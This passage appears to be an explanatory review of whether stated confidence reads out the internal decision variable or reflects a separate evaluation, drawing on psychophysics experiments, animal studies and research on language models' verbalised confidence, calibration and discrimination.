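# Whether stated confidence reads out the internal decision variable or is a separate report made afterwards

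## What could a stated confidence be reporting?

In psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, confidence usually means an estimate of whether one's own answer is correct. People express it in words ("fairly sure") or on a rating scale. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, express it as a phrase or a number when a user asks. Researchers disagree about where these statements come from. Stated confidence may reflect the same internal signal that produced the answer, may come from a separate assessment of the finished answer, or may depend little on either.

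Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.62 to option A and 0.38 to option B, so it answers A. When the user asks how sure it is, its reply is 95%. The 95 could be a badly scaled version of the 0.62. It could reflect further computation about the answer that the 0.62 does not contain. It could also be the number that tends to follow such a question in the training text. The two figures alone don't show which explanation is right. Anyone who wants to fix the report needs to know whether the model has a better number internally that it didn't output.

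### The decision variable

The decision variable is the internal quantity whose value determines which answer a person or a model chooses. In a standard laboratory task, for example, a cloud of dots drifts left or right, each direction equally often, and a person has to say which. The person's visual system produces a noisy measurement of the motion, x, where positive values favour "right" and negative values favour "left". The person answers "right" whenever x is above zero, so the sign of x determines the answer. Its size, |x|, is the distance from the boundary between the two answers.

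Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, a theoretical paper on how people judge their own choices, assume that the noise is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Measure x in units of the noise's standard deviation. Rightward motion then produces values that cluster around +d′/2 and leftward motion produces values that cluster around −d′/2, where d′ ("d-prime") is the gap between the two clusters. A large d′ means an easy task. For any given x, the ratio of the two curves' heights shows how much better "right" explains the measurement than "left" does:

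exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = exp(d′x)

The squared terms cancel, which is why the result is so simple. Since the two directions are equally likely beforehand, this ratio is also the odds of "right" against "left". Converting odds to a probability gives the chance that the chosen side is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′|x|))

At |x| = 1, the chance of being right under the formula is about 0.62 when d′ is 0.5, 0.73 when d′ is 1, and 0.88 when d′ is 2. It differs even though the measurement is equally far from the boundary in all three cases.

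A report of 95% needs d′|x| to be about 2.94. For the person at |x| = 1 and d′ = 0.5, d′|x| is 0.5, so they would be reporting as if the evidence were almost six times stronger, or the task almost six times easier, than it was.

### Four possible sources

A first-order readout is a confidence report computed directly from the decision variable. In Fleming and Daw's simplest model, the same signal is behind both the choice and the confidence. The report can still be inaccurate. *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, a modelling paper on human confidence ratings, allows the readout to multiply the evidence by a bias factor before a logistic curve turns it into a probability. A factor of about 5.9 turns 0.62 into 0.95, which is much too high but still computed from the signal behind the choice. A large gap between the stated confidence and the probability implied by the decision variable on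 one question is therefore weak evidence of a separate source. A better test is whether the report rises and falls with the decision variable over many questions.

In a second-order evaluation, a further process assesses the choice using partly different signals. Fleming and Daw compare this to rating someone else's answer, where the rater knows what the other person chose and has a separate, imperfect view of the evidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, the stated number reads out the probabilities that generated the answer, while on a second-order account it reflects an assessment of how well the finished answer fits the question. The model in the example might have been nearly undecided between A and B while generating its answer, then computed strong support for A once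 it had both the question and the answer as input.

Cue-based inference uses evidence that an observer could also see, such as how hard the question looks or how fluently the answer reads. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a possible case in Ruin Names, a test built around humorous edits of names. Accuracy was relatively low, yet the models' stated confidence and their answer probabilities moved closely together. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that confidence there may depend on how familiar a name looks or how it is spelled. Agreement between the two signals therefore doesn't prove that one reads the other, since both could be responding to the same visible cue.

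The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a habit of naming high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses carried a confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at the same few high values when the answers were wrong. The response format also matters. The model studied in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it answered with a number. Changing the format doesn't change the evidence about the question, so a difference that large suggests that some of the overconfidence comes from using numbers.

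A model's stated confidence may partly imitate its training text. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) estimated which training examples most influenced a model's stated confidence. For OLMo2-13B, an open model with public training data, examples that resembled the request for a confidence rating tended to outweigh examples that resembled the question and answer. The smaller OLMo2-7B showed the reverse. The influence scores are rough estimates, since nobody retrained the models without the examples, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that one explanation fits all models.

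A stated confidence could also combine habit with a readout of the internal decision variable. Habit could set a model's reports at around 90, while the readout moves them up to 95 or down to 85. Habit would then account for most of the number, but the small differences between questions would still carry information about the variable.

### Two senses of "post hoc"

People who distrust stated confidence often call it post hoc. They may mean that the report formed after the choice, or that it has no connection with what produced the choice, like a reason someone invents for a decision they have already made. Only the second would undermine the report, and a report that formed afterwards could still be connected with what produced the choice.

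The person watching the dots has answered "right" on a measurement of 1 with d′ at 0.5. If a second, independent measurement of the same quality arrives a moment later, the person should add the two, and the chance that "right" was correct becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−d′(x₁ + x₂))). A late measurement of +1 raises confidence from 0.62 to 0.73. A late measurement of −2 lowers it to 0.38, so the person should now think the answer was probably wrong. In both cases, the confidence report is formed after the choice but still includes all the evidence that drove it.

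A language model writes its text in order, so any confidence it states below its answer trivially comes after the answer. It is more informative to ask when the network computes that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues contrast two possibilities. The network may compute its confidence only when the request arrives, or it may do so automatically as the answer ends and store the result for later use. Their experiments, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, favour storage, so they deny that the reports are a "post-hoc reconstruction". But the stored signal is at the position directly after the answer, which makes it post hoc relative to the choice, though not relative to the request.

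The reverse combination, an early report unconnected to the decision variable, is also possible. If a prompt asks for the confidence before the answer, a model with a strong habit of saying 95 would still say 95. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state confidence before and after reasoning, points out that the position of the number determines what it can draw on. A rating given before any reasoning can reflect the question but not an answer the model has yet to write.

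### The source of a report and the quantity it expresses

Confidence reports that faithfully read out the decision variable can still measure different things. The person at |x| = 1 might report the probability of being correct, and would then give different ratings on easy and hard tasks. The same person might instead report the distance from the boundary, which is not a probability, and would then give the same rating on both.

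| | Expresses the probability of being correct | Expresses something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the decision variable** | "62%" at distance 1 with d′ = 0.5 | The distance itself, with the same rating on easy and hard tasks |
| **Draws on another signal** | "60%", because questions of this kind usually go right six times in ten | Readiness to stand by the answer, or a habitual "95%" |

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, compare models that include a rule based on distance alone and the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, which holds that reports depend on the evidence only through the posterior probability of each answer. Kumaran (2026) also provides a serious candidate for the lower right cell, arguing in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a language model's stated confidence is best read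 as a sign of whether the model will later commit to its answer or withhold it.

Telling the columns apart takes more care than one might expect. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, show that when the evidence is a single number, any steadily rising function of it can fit the same ratings. Say a person reports "high confidence" whenever |x| exceeds 1, on a task where d′ is always 1. The rule could be "distance above 1" or "probability above 0.73", and no quantity of data from that task will separate them. Mixing difficulties does. A person who applies the probability rule would need a distance of 2 when d′ is 0.5 and only 0.5 when d′ is 2, whereas the distance rule keeps its threshold at 1. (This assumes that the person can tell easy trials from hard ones.)

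### What counts as the decision variable in a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities) because the probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. With two possible answers, the probability of the preferred one is 1 / (1 + exp(−|LD|)), where LD is the difference between their logits. This is the dots formula with |LD| in place of d′|x|. The opening example has a logit difference of about 0.49.

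The scores come out of a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, the activations, at every token position, using the layer below and the tokens so far. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, for instance whether the answer is correct. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to find a direction for overconfidence. They took prompts in which a model had given its own wrong answer a high confidence rating, substituted the right answer, and averaged the difference in activations. They then subtracted a fraction of that average from the activations while the model produced its rating.

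A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, while successful steering shows that changing them alters what the model does. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on stored confidence, probes could read confidence at positions where steering did not change the confidence the model stated.

Several quantities inside the model could be the decision variable. The answer's token probability is the most direct candidate, since the logits determine which token the model selects. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested it with methods borrowed from animal research. They showed models pairs of noisy patches, asked which had the higher contrast, and compared trials with the same true difference in contrast. A larger logit difference still went with a higher chance of being right, so the logits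 carried evidence specific to each trial, beyond the difficulty of the images. The result held for other simple visual judgements and for comparing the populations of cities. On blurred scenes that required counting or searching, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern expected of a decision variable did not appear. The experimenters had no exact account of what the evidence should be in those tasks, and they leave open whether the logit difference is the decision variable there. Their tests also don't establish whether the logit difference expresses a probability or only something that rises with one.

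The answer's token probability is harder to define outside such tasks. An answer of several words has no single token probability, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several substitutes in use, including the probability of the whole sequence and a length-adjusted version. Even with identical answers, whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can depend on how a study compares them. Reasoning models write out a chain of steps first, and once those steps have named the answer, its probability rises almost to one. Kumaran and colleagues had to cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length to get a graded value.

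Superficial cues can also affect the answer probability. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found that phrases in the reasoning, including some with "perhaps" and "wait", helped predict the probability of the final answer. Telling models to avoid phrases associated with high confidence shifted the probabilities, though this instruction can also change the rest of the reasoning. A stated confidence that tracked the answer probability perfectly would reflect any influence these phrases have on it.

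A second candidate is agreement across repeated samples, or how often each answer comes up when the same question is run many times. For free text, Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the meanings were spread, a quantity called semantic entropy. Agreement and token probability can differ sharply in a reasoning model. If six of ten runs ended in A and four in B, each with an answer probability of 0.99, a stated confidence of 60% in A would be far below the token probability but would match the agreement exactly.

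The third possibility is a state in the model's activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a direction in the activations that carries well-calibrated information about accuracy and is nearly at right angles to the direction associated with stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted both the stated confidence and the answer probability, each well beyond what the other could explain. The paper interprets both as lossy readouts of a richer internal state. If so, they can differ because each loses different information. However, a state that predicts whether an answer is right counts as a decision variable only if someone shows that changing it changes the answer.

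A stated confidence can therefore differ from one candidate and still match another. Suppose the model in the example had reasoned before answering, and 19 of 20 fresh runs had ended in A. Its stated confidence of 95% would then differ from the 0.62 from a single run but match the agreement across runs.

### Scoring confidence against correctness

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five and gets four right, then states 50% on the other five and gets two right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages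 the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In this example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

Discrimination is the extent to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10, and has the lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

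The same ten answers with other confidence reports show how far the two measures can separate:

| Stated confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 50% on five | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100% on the first five, 60% on the others | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Adding ten points to every report doubles the calibration error but doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. A constant report of 60%, the model's average accuracy, has no calibration error but doesn't help find the four mistakes. *CALIBER* warns of this case, and careful studies report both figures because of it. The AUROC also works for outcomes other than correctness. Kumaran uses it to measure how well stated confidence predicts abstention, where the model declines to stand by its answer.

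Both measures compare reports with outcomes, so neither can identify a report's source. The constant 60% could be pure habit. Doing well on both measures doesn't identify the source either. Kumaran and colleagues note in their work on answer logits that a well-calibrated confidence score may still come from a rule of thumb that happens to predict correctness. Calibration is also a property of many answers together. If the model that said "95%" is wrong about A, that does not show miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives 95%.

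## Do people's confidence ratings equal the probability of being correct?

According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, a person's confidence is the posterior probability that the chosen answer is correct, given the evidence on that occasion and what the person already knew about the task. It is the most prominent theory of confidence in research on perception, partly because experimenters usually ask people to report this probability. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, split the hypothesis into three assumptions: the person knows the statistics of the task, such as how hard each trial is; estimates the probability of being correct rather than some other quantity; and does the calculation properly. An experimental result that contradicts the hypothesis shows only that at least one assumption is false, and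 much of the debate over such results is about which one.

The experiments test a slightly weaker claim than equality, because researchers let each person have their own cut-offs between ratings. Someone who says "very confident" whenever the probability of being correct exceeds 0.7 fits the hypothesis perfectly, even if that person would also put the probability at 99%. General overconfidence therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis, but reliably giving different ratings to situations with the same probability of being correct does.

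### The folded X

Researchers can test the hypothesis by looking for patterns that Bayesian confidence should produce. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) derived several of these patterns, and Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) found support for them in human ratings, in tasks that included judging sounds and answering general-knowledge questions. In the best-known pattern, the folded X, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as a task gets easier, so the two lines on a graph spread apart like half of an X.

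The reason is easiest to see with the drifting dots. On an easy trial, the measurement usually lands far on the correct side of the boundary. An error occurs only when noise pushes the measurement across the boundary, and it then tends to land just barely on the wrong side. The table gives the dots model's averages, first for the distance from the boundary and then for the probability of being correct as computed by someone who knows how hard each trial is.

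| | Hard (d′ = 0.5) | Medium (d′ = 1) | Easy (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, correct trials | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Distance, errors | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Probability, correct trials | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Probability, errors | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The folded X, in which confidence rises with ease on correct trials and falls with ease on errors, is neither sufficient nor necessary evidence that confidence ratings equal the probability of being correct. It isn't sufficient because the distance between the decision variable and the criterion shows the same pattern without anyone computing a probability. It isn't necessary because, when a person knows the difficulty of each trial, the Bayesian probability of being correct rises with ease even on errors, since the same distance is stronger evidence on an easy trial. A Bayesian who can't tell easy trials from hard ones does produce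 the folded X, because they have to apply one formula to all trials and their confidence then depends only on distance.

Whether people's confidence follows the folded-X pattern depends on what makes the task easier. Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, analysed data from 55 people who judged whether a striped patch leaned to the left or right of a 45° line and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The experimenters separately varied the patch's contrast, which is easy to see, and how far it leaned from the line. Larger leans produced the folded X, with confidence rising by 0.14 per step on correct trials and falling by 0.05 on errors. Higher contrast raised confidence on both, by 0.25 per step on correct trials and 0.15 on errors. A second experiment, with moving dots and 17 people, found changes in the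 same directions, but those on errors fell just short of statistical significance.

The split is roughly what one would expect from a Bayesian observer who can see the contrast but not the size of the lean. Two further results weaken this explanation. Neural networks that Xue and colleagues trained on the same kind of patches showed the folded X for both manipulations, so being good at the task doesn't by itself produce higher confidence in high-contrast errors. The researchers also reanalysed their earlier experiments, in which people had explicit information about the difficulty. The folded X disappeared, but confidence in errors did not clearly rise as the task got easier, which it should have done if people had used the information fully. Their data partly support another account, in which people combine the evidence for their answer with a general impression of how clear the stimulus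 was.

Brain activity that follows only the distance from the boundary would also follow the folded X, which scientists have often taken as a sign that a brain area represents confidence.

### Tests in which the rules disagree

A more informative experiment uses evidence with at least two parts, so that different rules for computing confidence rank the same situations differently. Aitchison and colleagues showed 26 people two brief displays of striped patches and asked which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each display produces its own internal signal. Confidence could depend on the difference between the two signals, on the signal from the chosen display alone, or on the probability of being correct (the Bayesian rule). The Bayesian rule behaves much like the difference rule when both signals are large, and more like the chosen-signal rule when both are small.

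Eleven of the participants gave their answer first and then rated their confidence on a separate scale. If everyone is assumed to use the same rule, their data favoured the Bayesian rule by a factor of about 10²⁵. The other fifteen gave their answer and confidence together, with a single marker on one line, and under the same assumption the factor was about 10⁴. When the researchers allowed the rule to vary between people, roughly half of this group fitted the Bayesian rule and half fitted the rule that uses only the chosen signal. The researchers suggest that giving both responses at once may have been too demanding.

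This is the main direct evidence for the hypothesis. When Xue and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they knew of no other model comparison that supported it. But this comparison tested the Bayesian rule against only two alternatives, and Adler and Ma object that the stimuli covered a small region in which the rules make similar predictions.

In Adler and Ma's own experiment, the predictions differed more. Eleven people sorted briefly shown tilted shapes into two categories. In one task, the categories had average tilts of 4° to opposite sides of horizontal. In the other, both categories were horizontal on average, but one had a standard deviation of 3° and the other 12°. A shape close to horizontal probably belonged to the narrower category, but how close it had to be depended on how clearly the person had seen it. People therefore had to take their own uncertainty into account to do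 this second task optimally. The experimenters varied that uncertainty over six levels and collected 4,320 test trials from each person.

Each model was scored by how well it predicted responses left out of the fitting, measured in log-likelihood summed over people. A lead of more than 5 is usually considered very strong evidence. The Bayesian model beat a model that ignores uncertainty by 2,265, so people do adjust their confidence to how well they saw. Two rules of thumb beat an improved version of the Bayesian model, by 1,398 and 1,167. Under these rules, people respond using a simple linear or quadratic function of the measurement and the uncertainty, without computing a posterior. Both rules can produce nearly Bayesian behaviour, which may be why cruder tests miss the difference.

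Adler and Ma also checked whether the response format explained their disagreement with Aitchison and colleagues. They repeated the experiment with separate responses for category and confidence and with feedback after each trial. The linear rule still fit better, by 396.

People's category choices also departed from the Bayesian rule. When Adler and Ma fitted only the choices from the first experiment, the linear rule again fit better than the Bayesian one, this time by 595. In a further experiment with the second task alone, the two rules fit the choices about equally well. Whatever people were computing in place of the posterior, they may have used it for both the choice and the confidence rating.

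### More than two possible answers

When a question has two possible answers and the chosen one has probability p of being correct, the other has probability 1 − p. The gap between them is 2p − 1, which rises and falls with p, so confidence ratings on such questions cannot show whether a person's confidence follows p or the gap. Questions with three possible answers can distinguish the two, because the gap between the chosen answer and the next most probable one then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

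Suppose the posterior probabilities of three answers are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in one situation, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in another. The best answer is equally likely to be right in both, so the Bayesian confidence hypothesis predicts equal ratings. The gap rule predicts much higher confidence in the second situation, where the best answer leads by 0.25 rather than 0.05. People might instead respond to overall uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Entropy is 1.23 bits in the first situation and 1.5 bits in the second, so this rule predicts higher confidence in the first.

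Someone following the gap rule can be more confident when they are less likely to be right. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, the gap between the top two is 0.175. With 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the gap is only 0.05, so they would be less confident even though their best option is more likely to be correct.

Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, built a task around this difference. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots, each representing a group of people seen from above, and decided which group a single black dot belonged to. They then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The clouds stayed on the screen until the participant responded, so the uncertainty came mainly from the clouds' overlap. By moving the clouds and the black dot, the experimenters could produce many combinations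 of the three posteriors.

Li and Ma compared the rules by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes adjustable parameters. Lower is better, and for a single data set a lead of 10 points means that the better model is about 150 times as likely. Summed over participants, the gap rule beat the Bayesian rule by 391 points in the first experiment (13 people), 541 in the second (11 people) and 100 in the third (11 people). It beat the entropy rule by more than 1,100 points in each experiment. In Li and Ma's simulations, the positions of the black dot were enough to explain the smaller lead over the Bayesian rule in the third experiment. More of the dots lay far out to one side, where all the rules predict high confidence. The smaller lead therefore doesn't show that feedback made people more Bayesian, although only the third experiment had a true category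 on each trial and gave feedback about it.

The reversed ordering makes the rule look stranger than it is. Li and Ma point out that a person's estimate of the posteriors is noisy, so the answer that seems best may not be the one that a perfect calculation would favour. This error is more likely when the gap between the two highest posteriors is small. Confidence would then approximate the probability of having chosen the best available answer, which is sensible to report but is not the probability of being correct. Alternatively, people may drop the least likely answer early and treat the problem as a choice between two.

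Experiments with three options have given conflicting results. In a 2023 study by Comay and colleagues, where each trial had an objectively right answer, the rule that best described confidence was the top posterior minus the average of the other two. Li and Ma had already observed that this rule is equivalent to the Bayesian one. If the top posterior is p, the average of the other two is (1 − p)/2, so the difference is (3p − 1)/2, which depends only on p. On the formulas alone, the study supports the view that confidence follows the probability of being correct rather than the gap between the top two posteriors.

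In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight options. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits, and the researchers tested seven confidence rules in a neural network trained on similar images. The best-fitting rule used the gap between the two highest raw activations in the network's output layer, which correspond roughly to a language model's logits. It outperformed the gap between the two highest probabilities by an average of 15.66 AIC points per person, and the Bayesian rule by 80.59.

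The second of these margins greatly overstates the Bayesian rule's deficit. Shekhar and colleagues also tested the top posterior minus the average of the other seven, which equals (8p − 1)/7. Because every rule had freely adjustable cut-offs, this rule should fit exactly as well as p itself, yet it trailed the winner by only 11.64 points. The gap of about 69 points between the two must come from the fitting procedure or some other detail of the implementation. The reported fits therefore still put the Bayesian rule behind, but by no more than about 12 points.

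### When people know how hard the task is

Xue and colleagues returned to two options and varied the difficulty to distinguish the Bayesian hypothesis from the alternative that people place their cut-offs directly on the raw sensory evidence. In the dots example, a cut-off on the raw evidence stays at a distance of 1 whatever the difficulty, while a Bayesian's cut-off moves from 2 on the hard trials to 0.5 on the easy ones.

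To measure this, the researchers calculated a change score for each cut-off by dividing the difference between its values in the hard and easy conditions by their sum. If a cut-off stays at a distance of 1 in both conditions, its change score for distance is 0. Its log-odds equal d′ times the distance, so they rise from 0.5 in the hard condition to 2 in the easy one, which gives a score of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The Bayesian's cut-offs score 0.6 for distance and 0 for log-odds.

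In all three experiments, 20 people judged whether a noisy striped patch leaned left or right, at three levels of contrast, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They earned points for reporting accurate probabilities, which gave them a reason to rate their confidence as the Bayesian hypothesis describes. The experiments differed in how much people knew about the difficulty.

| Information about difficulty | Change in distance | Change in log-odds | Average AIC lead of the raw-evidence models |
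|---|---|---|---|
| Only what people could see | 0.09 | 0.44 | 2,122 |
| A cue before every trial | 0.17 | 0.46 | 591 |
| One difficulty for 120 trials in a row, with feedback on each | 0.19 | 0.51 | 361 |

The cut-offs stayed much closer to a fixed distance than to a fixed probability. For each experiment, Xue and colleagues built eight pairs of models, each with a raw-evidence model and a Bayesian one. The pairs varied in whether the cut-offs were symmetric, whether people had occasional lapses of attention, and whether the ratings had noise of their own. The raw-evidence model fit better in every pair, and in the first experiment even the worst raw-evidence model fit better than the best Bayesian one. The AIC lead was larger in that experiment partly because it had almost four times as many trials per person as the others.

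The small movements in distance go in the Bayesian direction, but in the first experiment they need not reflect any use of probability, because lapses and noise in the ratings make the measured cut-offs drift towards zero, more so on easy trials. The third experiment contains a stronger hint that people use probability. The change scores were 0.24 for distance and 0.77 for log-odds in its first half, and 0.47 and 0.52 in its second half, nearly halfway between the two rules. This analysis was exploratory and the data for each half are limited, but it suggests that people may move towards reporting a probability with enough practice and feedback.

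Adler and Ma rejected a rule that ignores uncertainty, whereas Xue and colleagues favour one whose cut-offs hardly change with uncertainty. Part of this conflict comes from the units. Xue and colleagues measure evidence in multiples of the sensory noise, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people divide by that noise before applying their cut-offs. If people do, a cut-off fixed at 1 on this scale would be an angle that grew in proportion to uncertainty as the view got blurrier, much like the linear rule that did well in Adler and Ma's study.

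### Could people be Bayesian with wrong beliefs?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that people do estimate the probability of being correct but misjudge the task. In that case, only one of the three assumptions fails, the one about knowing the task. Suppose a person treats every trial as if d′ were 1. When the evidence is a distance of 1 from the boundary, this person would always report 73% confidence, although the true probability of being correct is 62% on the hard trials and 88% on the easy ones. These ratings would look the same as those of someone who puts cut-offs on raw evidence.

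Xue and colleagues think this unlikely for their second and third experiments, in which people knew the difficulty level and had practised each level with feedback. They suspect the false assumption is that people estimate a probability, since the raw-evidence rule fits the data without extra assumptions. They also admit that their results can't settle the question. The drift late in the third experiment is compatible with either view, because people might have been correcting a mistaken belief about how much difficulty matters or learning from feedback where to put their cut-offs.

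Adler and Ma tested two wrong beliefs. Allowing people to misjudge how spread out the categories were improved the Bayesian model's score by 908, but it still scored 768 worse than the quadratic rule. Allowing them instead to misjudge their own sensory noise improved the score by 1,310, but left it 362 worse than the quadratic rule. So these two wrong beliefs explain a good part of the misfit, but not all of it. Adding more beliefs could eventually make the model fit, but the hypothesis would then rule out hardly any pattern of ratings, and its defenders would need an independent way to find out what people believe.

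The reply works better as a defence of the Bayesian approach in general. All three of Li and Ma's rules, including the gap rule, which fit best, start from a posterior distribution. Their results therefore count against one use of the posterior but leave open whether people compute one. The raw-evidence results are harder to reconcile with the Bayesian approach, because the best-fitting rule doesn't require a posterior.

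### Evidence for the chosen answer

Some researchers have proposed that people base their confidence on the evidence for the answer they chose and neglect the evidence against it, which is called the positive-evidence bias. If the signals for two answers are 6 and 4 on one trial and 3 and 1 on another, the lead is 2 on both trials, but a person with the bias would be more confident on the first.

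Aitchison and colleagues' rule based on the chosen display alone is a version of this idea, and it fitted about half of the people who gave a single combined response. Other experiments support the idea less. In Adler and Ma's task with a narrow and a wide category, steeply tilted shapes are rare in both, so a steeper tilt matches the wide category less well, and the narrow category even less. People who chose the wide category became more confident as the tilt grew, which makes sense if they compared the two categories but not if they considered only the one they chose. In Shekhar and colleagues' experiment with digits, the positive-evidence rule did 58.68 points worse than the raw gap and predicted too much confidence on errors. The bias may be real under some response formats, but it doesn't explain confidence in general.

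### Reading out something other than a probability

People's ratings could be a first-order readout even if they do not express the probability of being correct. The raw-evidence rule, for example, is a first-order readout because it takes confidence from the same measurement that determined the answer.

When there are several options, a person chooses the one with the most support, so the gap between the best two measures how close the person came to choosing differently, as distance from the boundary does with two options. The top posterior, which is the probability of being correct, doesn't measure this. It is 0.50 in both of the earlier examples, although in one of them the choice was nearly a toss-up between two answers. In this respect the gap is a more direct readout of the decision than the probability of being correct, so evidence that people follow the gap rule doesn't indicate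 that they evaluate their answer a second time.

These model comparisons don't establish that confidence is a readout, because Adler and Ma, Li and Ma, and Xue and colleagues all assumed that the choice and the rating start from the same measurement. They only asked which function of that measurement fits the ratings best. Testing this assumption requires an experiment in which the choice and the confidence rating could give different weight to the same information.

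In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, Constant, Pereira and colleagues (2023) had people judge the direction of two successive clouds of moving dots. Participants knew that the second cloud would move right if they had judged the first correctly and left if they had not. Someone who felt sure about the first cloud therefore had a strong reason to expect the second to move right. The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave this expectation, on a scale where 1 is ideal and higher numbers mean they used it too little.

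The weight was 2.17 for the choices and 1.27 for the confidence ratings. People largely neglected the expectation when choosing but took more account of it when rating their choice. Statistical support for the difference was weak in this first experiment, with an 89% credible interval of 0.03 to 1.77. In a second experiment, people had to wait two seconds before choosing, in case the ratings had only benefited from extra time. The difference remained, with weights of 3.97 for the choices and 1.39 for the ratings, and an interval of 0.50 to 4.64.

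If confidence were computed from the decision variable alone, the ratings should have neglected the expectation as much as the choices did. They neglected it less, which brought them closer to the probability of being correct than the choices were. Confidence reports can therefore become more Bayesian by departing from a pure readout of the decision variable.

The extra weight on expectations doesn't always bring confidence closer to the probability of being correct. Constant, Filevich and Mamassian (2025), in *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, studied people's lifelong expectation that things move slowly. This expectation makes lines seen through a round window appear to drift at right angles to their orientation. People made two judgements of direction and then chose the one they felt surer about. They tended to choose judgements that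 the expectation had helped with, even after the researchers allowed for differences in performance. The best-fitting model used the expectation once to form the perceptual judgement and again as a separate cue to confidence. Counting the same information twice would make people surer than the evidence warrants whenever what they see agrees with what they expected.

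## Do animals judge their choices with the same signal that made them?

The comparisons of confidence rules in people mostly relied on the assumption that the choice and the confidence rating start from the same measurement. Animal experiments can test this more directly. Researchers can record from single neurons while a rat or monkey decides, and they can excite or silence part of its brain to see whether this changes the choice, the confidence, or both. Animals can't fill in a rating scale, though, so researchers have to design tasks that reward them for acting on their confidence.

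### Waiting for a reward

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained ten rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go to the left or right port, depending on which was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. A correct choice earned a drop of water after an unpredictable delay of half a second to eight seconds. After an error, the rat got neither water nor any sign that it was wrong, so it eventually gave up and started a new trial. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long the rats would wait when they were right.

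The longer a rat waits in vain, the less likely it is that it chose correctly. Let C be the probability of being correct when the rat arrives at the port. The delays roughly followed an exponential distribution with a time constant τ of 1.5 seconds, so after t seconds without water the probability has fallen to

C·exp(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C·exp(−t/τ))

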